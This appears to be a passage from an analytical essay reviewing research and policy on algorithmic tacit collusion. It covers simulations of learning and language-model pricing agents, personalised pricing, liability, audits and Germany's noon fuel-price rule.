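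*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most of these experiments pair identical or nearly identical sellers, while real firms use different models, instructions and data. Fish and colleagues tested a mild difference by giving the two sellers different instructions. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more than its rival. A firm that noticed this would have a reason to rewrite its instructions.

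### High prices without collusion

In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues compared a wider range of programs in a more competitive market, where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. They first matched seven conventional learning algorithms against each other and against copies of themselves for ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings that did not include one algorithm, UCB, 20 ended close to the competitive price.

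One of the seven was PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that programmers normally run on a neural network. It moved towards competitive prices even when the products differed. This is the least favourable result so far for a literal reading of Ezrachi and Stucke's title, which refers to neural networks. But Q-learning wasn't among the seven, and Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain above 77% for Q-learning sellers with identical products. The type of algorithm seems to matter at least as much as the type of market.

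Two UCB sellers behaved very differently. Their prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits and doesn't observe the rival's price, so neither seller could have been deliberately punishing the other. A seller could have earned more by changing its price, but the algorithm didn't learn this. So the objection that high prices may reflect failed learning holds for the UCB sellers but not for the Q-learning sellers. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop programs that perform badly. I am less confident of this when both firms are making nearly monopoly profits, since neither has much reason to drop its program.

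In tests by Bichler and colleagues, language models kept prices high, even for identical products, when they set a new price every period and had the full record of rival prices. Other models received only summaries and chose a spread of prices to use for the next 25 periods. When two of these competed, prices fell towards the competitive level. In some mixed markets, one model kept its price high while the other regularly sold just below it, and both prices stayed above cost.

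All of these results come from simulations. According to Fish and colleagues, airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but the experiments don't show how such tools affect fares.

### Who answers for a price that nobody chose

Vestager wanted firms to answer for their pricing programs and added that "they had better know how that system works". Ezrachi and Stucke welcomed this in *Algorithmic Collusion*, but still asked what form the liability should take.

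The note lists three approaches to liability that the European Commission was considering for autonomous systems in general. The first was strict liability, which applies without proof of fault. The second would hold liable whoever creates a major risk and benefits from it, and the third whoever is best placed to reduce the risk or bear its cost. The Commission was also considering insurance schemes. Ezrachi and Stucke saw a problem with basing liability on risk. When a driverless car hits someone, the injury is obvious, but customers who pay too much may never know it. A more basic difficulty is that all three approaches assign the cost of a harm, and competition law doesn't currently hold firms liable for the harm caused by tacit collusion.

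Ezrachi and Stucke also considered treating the conduct as market manipulation. They modelled this approach on the case of Athena Capital Research, a trading firm that paid a $1 million penalty in 2014, without admitting guilt, after US regulators accused it of manipulating closing share prices. Athena had named its algorithm "Gravy", and its employees wrote emails about "owning the game". A firm whose program learned to collude unprompted would have no such emails, and other firms have presumably become more careful about what they write.

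Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, thought the discussion "a bit alarmist" and defended firms' efforts to understand and respond to markets. Ezrachi and Stucke replied that firms were already using pricing algorithms to avoid price wars, that growing concentration in the American economy put more markets at risk, and that the difficulty of interpreting neural networks was no excuse for apathy. This is a reasonable answer about ordinary pricing software. On self-learning systems, Ohlhausen had the better case in 2017, when the evidence consisted of results from the games poker, Go and Wolfpack, though her case would be harder to make now.

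Sethi, who thinks the Sherman Act already covers Digital Eye, argues that software removes the two usual obstacles, ambiguous evidence and the lack of a sensible remedy. A court can run the program in a simulated market and see whether it rewards high prices and punishes low ones. If it does, the court can order the firm to use a different program, and need not set prices or hide them from buyers. On this theory, tacit collusion, which is otherwise lawful, becomes an unlawful agreement when a firm uses a collusive program it could have avoided.

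No court has decided a Digital Eye case yet, but one recent ruling suggests that such a case could fail. In 2024 a federal court let the Federal Trade Commission proceed with its claim over Project Nessie, an Amazon pricing algorithm. But according to Sethi, the court treated Nessie as the conduct of a single firm, which the FTC Act covers only if there is evidence of anticompetitive intent, and there is no such evidence in Digital Eye.

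Sethi's argument about remedies is persuasive, but the test would be harder to run than it sounds. The Q-learning sellers lost most of their extra profit when paired with a new seller, so a program might show no collusion in a court's test and still collude with its usual rival. The language models' prices changed with the information they received and how often they set a price, so the court would have to reproduce the firm's exact set-up. And a test for punishment would clear two UCB sellers, even though they charge close to the highest price allowed.

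## Secret discounts, harm to buyers and the proposed counter-measures

Tacit collusion works best when rivals can see each other's prices, so a seller that discounts in secret should be able to undermine it. Ezrachi and Stucke agree in their OECD note, *Algorithmic Collusion*, and think competition authorities may welcome such discounts. But in the abstract of their 2017 paper, they warn that secret deals online could sometimes leave consumers worse off.

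### From secret discounts to personal prices

Suppose all the petrol stations in a town charge €1.80 a litre, and competition would bring the price down to €1.60. One station emails some drivers a voucher for 10 cents off each litre. Its rivals can't see the voucher and don't respond, so at this stage the secret deal helps these drivers, who pay €1.70.

But the station also has data on its customers, and with enough of it, the station can offer each driver the smallest discount that will bring them in. If its records suggest that a driver would come for 2 cents off, it has no reason to offer her 10. Ezrachi and Stucke call this behavioural discrimination. Sellers stop setting prices for whole groups, such as students, and charge each buyer close to the most they would pay. Sellers also use personal data to sell people things they wouldn't otherwise have bought.

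Simple versions of secret discounts existed in 2017. A shopper who goes straight to a seller's website often pays more than one who arrives from a price-comparison site, because the seller assumes the direct visitor hasn't looked elsewhere. A shopper who leaves goods in the online basket may get a surprise coupon.

Sellers ultimately want the buyer to stop shopping around, according to Ezrachi and Stucke, who call this the Truman Show. The name comes from the film whose hero doesn't know his home town is a television set. The buyer sees a personal price and mistakes it for the market price.

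As long as a driver can still pay €1.80 at the pump, a voucher can only save her money on that tank. But she loses out if she stops comparing prices and pays more later, or if the offer leads her to buy something she didn't want. The posted price may also rise once the drivers most likely to object to it have vouchers. Ezrachi and Stucke claim only that secret deals can backfire under certain market conditions.

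Nazzini and Henderson point out in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* (2024) that the evidence on personalised prices is mixed. They cite Dubé and Misra's finding that personalised pricing cut consumers' total surplus, the gap between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, by 23% compared with a uniform price, although more than 60% of customers paid less. In a model by Choe and colleagues, where firms track their own customers, consumers gain overall. Neither study starts from a market where sellers already collude tacitly, so neither tests Ezrachi and Stucke's claim directly.

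### High posted prices, private offers

Ezrachi and Stucke also describe a hybrid case that combines tacit collusion with behavioural discrimination. They divide a petrol station's customers into three groups. Loyal customers come without a discount. Low-value customers buy the cheapest fuel and nothing else. High-value customers also buy snacks and lottery tickets, and perhaps pay interest on the station's credit card. No station gains much by cutting its posted price to attract low-value customers, so the posted price stays at the collusive level for them and for loyal customers. The stations compete for high-value customers through personal offers, which rivals can't see.

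Their main evidence that sellers can pick out such customers is a randomised trial involving about 1.5 million customers of the Las Vegas casino company MGM, which Nair, Misra and colleagues (2013) describe in *Big Data and Marketing Analytics in Gaming*. MGM's earlier promotions hadn't separated people who needed an incentive from those who would have come without one. The new model used each customer's past visits and data on similar people to estimate how that customer would respond to each kind of offer. Someone who had spent little on a single visit could still get an offer if similar customers had later spent a lot.

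Each campaign earned $1 million to $5 million more than MGM's usual marketing would have, or about 20 cents more for each dollar spent on promotions. MGM's president was one of the researchers, so the company had an interest in the result, but the random assignment makes the finding fairly convincing.

The trial shows that targeting works, but it doesn't show that casinos colluded, because it compared one company's new marketing with its old marketing and didn't examine rivals' prices. Ezrachi and Stucke write only that other casinos were "presumably" just as uninterested in low-value players. The extra profits also don't show that customers lost out, since some of the gain came from matching the type of offer to the customer.

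Ezrachi and Stucke accept that sellers may compete if they disagree about which customers are valuable, but they expect algorithms to identify the same ones. That could make competition fiercer, because every station would then pursue the same drivers. They conclude that the hybrid case "harms everyone", but high-value drivers are harmed only if a station can keep them after winning them, which is difficult when another station is across the road.

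### The claim about wealth

Ezrachi and Stucke say in their abstract that technology is changing how competition works and therefore how society distributes wealth. They argue that buyers pay more than they would under competition and that sellers keep the difference. Buyers don't notice, because prices still move and discounts still appear. In their 2016 interview with ProMarket, they had already suggested that online markets may look more competitive than they are.

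Ezrachi and Stucke's evidence for higher prices comes mostly from the petrol studies and a2i's marketing. For the wider claim about wealth, they cite US research on rising concentration and profits, which isn't about algorithms. They don't estimate how much money moves from buyers to sellers, or whose it is. Such a transfer increases inequality only if the sellers' owners are richer than their customers, which is likely, but the paper doesn't show it. The Chilean study comes closest to showing it, because margins there rose most in low-income areas.

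Governments have started to regulate personalised pricing directly. In August 2023 Italy issued a decree that sought to ban personalised air fares based on profiling. According to Nazzini and Henderson, Italy handed the matter to its competition authority instead after the European Commission intervened. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires most businesses that set individual prices by algorithm to tell customers that the price is based on their personal data. This could make buyers better informed, but it doesn't limit the price.

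### Auditing the algorithms

Ezrachi and Stucke don't present any of their counter-measures as a cure. Officials and experts at the OECD's 2017 meeting thought many of the options might work poorly or harm digital markets, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018), which recommends gradual change.

An audit would resemble a merger review. The authority would run a firm's program in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and predict its effect on competition. Ezrachi and Stucke warn that a self-learning program may change after the audit, and that a firm can easily give an approved program a new goal. The authority would also need a lot of expertise, access to trade secrets and some idea of what prices would have been without the algorithms. Neural networks might be impossible to audit effectively. Firms could instead follow a code of practice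 when designing their programs, with random inspections, but somebody would still have to decide what the code should forbid.

Nazzini and Henderson are more optimistic. They distinguish technical audits, in which experts read the code, from empirical audits, in which experts feed a program inputs and record what it does. Empirical audits suit neural networks better. They also have an advantage over tests on people, because a program should respond to simulated data exactly as it would to real data.

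Researchers and authorities have already used this method, though not to look for collusion. One team studied Uber's surge pricing by running 43 simulated copies of its app for four weeks. The European Commission analysed the equivalent of 1.7 billion search queries to show that Google favoured its own shopping service.

Financial regulation offers a model for compulsory testing. EU law requires trading firms to test their algorithms in a simulated market before using them on an exchange. Nazzini and Henderson suggest a similar rule for pricing programs with many users. In Britain, a 2024 law lets the competition authority order firms to test or demonstrate their algorithms, but only under its special regime for digital markets.

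### The collusion incubator

The incubator, which attracted press attention in 2017, is a more ambitious form of testing. An authority would collect the pricing algorithms used in a market, along with market data, and run its own algorithms alongside them until its own responded as the industry's did. It could then change the conditions, for example by adding a seller with a greater need for quick profits or by slowing down price changes, and see whether collusion continued. It could also try out most of the other counter-measures before anyone used them on real customers. Ezrachi and Stucke admit that the simulation would be fairly static and would miss long-term changes in the market and the algorithms.

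In a later paper, *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Ezrachi and Stucke write that scholars were "taking up our suggestion" and cite early results from Calvano's team. This gives the suggestion too much credit. Tesauro and Kephart had published research on pricing with Q-learning in 2002, and Calvano's team built its own sellers and an artificial market, whereas the proposed incubator would use firms' real algorithms and data. Ezrachi and Stucke still wanted someone to test "algorithms deployed in the field".

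They also cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who had people play 600 rounds against an algorithm designed to push them into collusion. In each round, both sides chose how much to produce. Collusion took about 400 rounds to establish, compared with about 800 when two people played each other.

Other simulations come closer to the incubator's purpose of finding out what prevents collusion. Nazzini and Henderson describe work by Asker and colleagues in which programs that learned only from the results of their own choices tended towards near-monopoly prices. Programs that also learned what other prices would have earned reached competitive prices. Harrington has proposed using tests like these to identify types of algorithm that the law could ban.

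The tools authorities have built so far mostly search price data for signs of a cartel. Greece's system, for example, collects prices for more than 60,000 products from online retailers once a day, which is probably not often enough to catch algorithms reacting to each other.

### Slower price changes and the Perth problem

If algorithms support collusion by matching discounts instantly, a government could delay their price responses. A discounter would then have time to win customers and build a reputation for low prices. Ezrachi and Stucke cite the fuel rules in Austria and Western Australia as examples.

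Ezrachi and Stucke report earlier in the same note that six firms learned to collude tacitly in Perth, where Western Australia's rule applied. They don't explain why a scheme that helped firms collude should also be a model for stopping collusion.

The rule could be defended as having delayed collusion, but nobody knows how long collusion would have taken to develop without it. Besides slowing price changes, the scheme let every firm see its rivals' prices for the next day, and with one price per station per day, BP's Thursday increases must have been easy to spot.

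A day's delay is also very short by the standards of the repeated game. If sellers can't change their prices for T years, undercutting pays only if

1 − δᵀ > 1/n,

where n is the number of sellers and δ is now the value today of a euro earned next year. With six sellers and interest at 5%, T has to be more than 3.7 years. Real retaliation is milder than in this model, where prices fall to cost for good, so a shorter delay might be enough. Even so, a delay of one day would have to work mainly in other ways, for example by helping a discounter build its reputation.

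Ezrachi and Stucke also suggest a variant in which sellers can cut prices at once but must wait to raise them. The rule is meant to protect discounters, but they warn that it could discourage discounting. A large firm could punish a discounter by undercutting it, and the discounter couldn't quickly raise its price again.

Germany has tried something close to this variant. Since April 2026 petrol stations there may raise prices only at noon, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026). The government's first evaluation, published in June, found that stations were making only six or seven price changes a day and that prices were steadier, but that fuel had probably not become cheaper, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. In August independent stations called on the government to scrap the rule, saying it pushed prices up. About two thirds of those surveyed by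 their trade association wanted it abolished completely, according to Express' *Wirkt preistreibend*. They have an interest in the outcome, but their complaint is plausible, since a station that can't raise its price again until the next day has a reason to set a high price at noon. By September the upper house of parliament was considering abolition, and ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that prices hadn't fallen as hoped.

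This is discouraging for the idea, but it isn't a clean test, because the Iran war pushed fuel prices up sharply and the government temporarily cut energy tax. These reports also don't separate stations that use pricing algorithms from the rest.

Ezrachi and Stucke also suggested that governments could publish a "competitive" benchmark in petrol apps, so drivers could see how much more each station charged. They worried that officials might get the benchmark wrong or that firms might inflate it. Germany will go further and set maximum fuel prices by formula for at least three months from 1 January 2027, according to The News International's *Germany finalises fuel price cap taking effect in January 2027* (2026). A cap limits prices, but it also gives stations an obvious price to converge on.

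### Hiding prices from sellers

Governments could also try to hide information from sellers but not from buyers. This is fairly easy in public procurement. Officials often open sealed bids in public, which lets cartel members check that nobody has cheated. An inspector could open them privately instead. For online shopping, Ezrachi and Stucke imagine comparison sites that show prices to customers but block sellers' algorithms. They concede that this might make shopping around harder and start an arms race that sellers, who have more money and better technology, would probably win.

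Sellers may also be able to infer information that is hidden from them. In Alberta's wholesale electricity market, bids were anonymous, but in 2013 the regulator raised concerns that firms were marking their bids with recognisable patterns. Nazzini and Henderson describe a study in which machine learning identified the bidder with 86% accuracy. After the regulator's report, firms seemed to randomise their bids and the accuracy dropped, but within three months it was back to 82%. Even when sellers do lose the information, prices may not fall, as Byrne and de Roos found when one petrol firm lost access to its rivals' data.

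### Merger control

Merger control could stop markets from becoming concentrated enough for tacit collusion. Authorities already worry about coordination when a merger reduces three competitors to two. In their later paper, Ezrachi and Stucke suggest that where algorithms make collusion likely, authorities should also investigate mergers from four to three and perhaps from five to four.

In the OECD note, they add that an authority could consider how badly the target firm needs cash. A firm with heavy debts may prefer quick sales to the future profits of collusion, so a merger could remove a useful discounter. The need would have to be urgent, because even a firm that pays 30% interest a year values a euro tomorrow at about 0.9993 euros today. They acknowledge that merger control also can't help when collusion results from the switch to algorithms itself or from a rival leaving the market.

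### Algorithms for buyers and against collusion

Buyers could use software of their own. Ezrachi and Stucke imagine an app that tells nearby stations a driver needs petrol and collects quotes that rival stations can't see. This gives each station a reason to undercut the posted price. But it also brings back the problem of personal prices, because a station that knows who is asking can tailor its quote to that driver.

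Small buyers could also pool their purchases into larger, less predictable orders, which sellers would be more tempted to compete for. Ezrachi and Stucke cite Levenstein and Suslow's warning that large customers often accept concessions for themselves instead of breaking up a cartel. If buyers' algorithms became powerful enough, they might tacitly collude against sellers.

A government could instead release an algorithm that sends confusing price signals to disrupt collusion. Nazzini and Henderson report that Abada and Lambin tested a related idea in a simulated energy market. During training, the researchers added a maverick firm that bid aggressively when the others seemed to be colluding and cautiously at other times. Collusive outcomes became less common and overall welfare improved, but this was in a market they controlled. Ezrachi and Stucke expect sellers' algorithms in a real market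 to learn to predict and counter the disruption.
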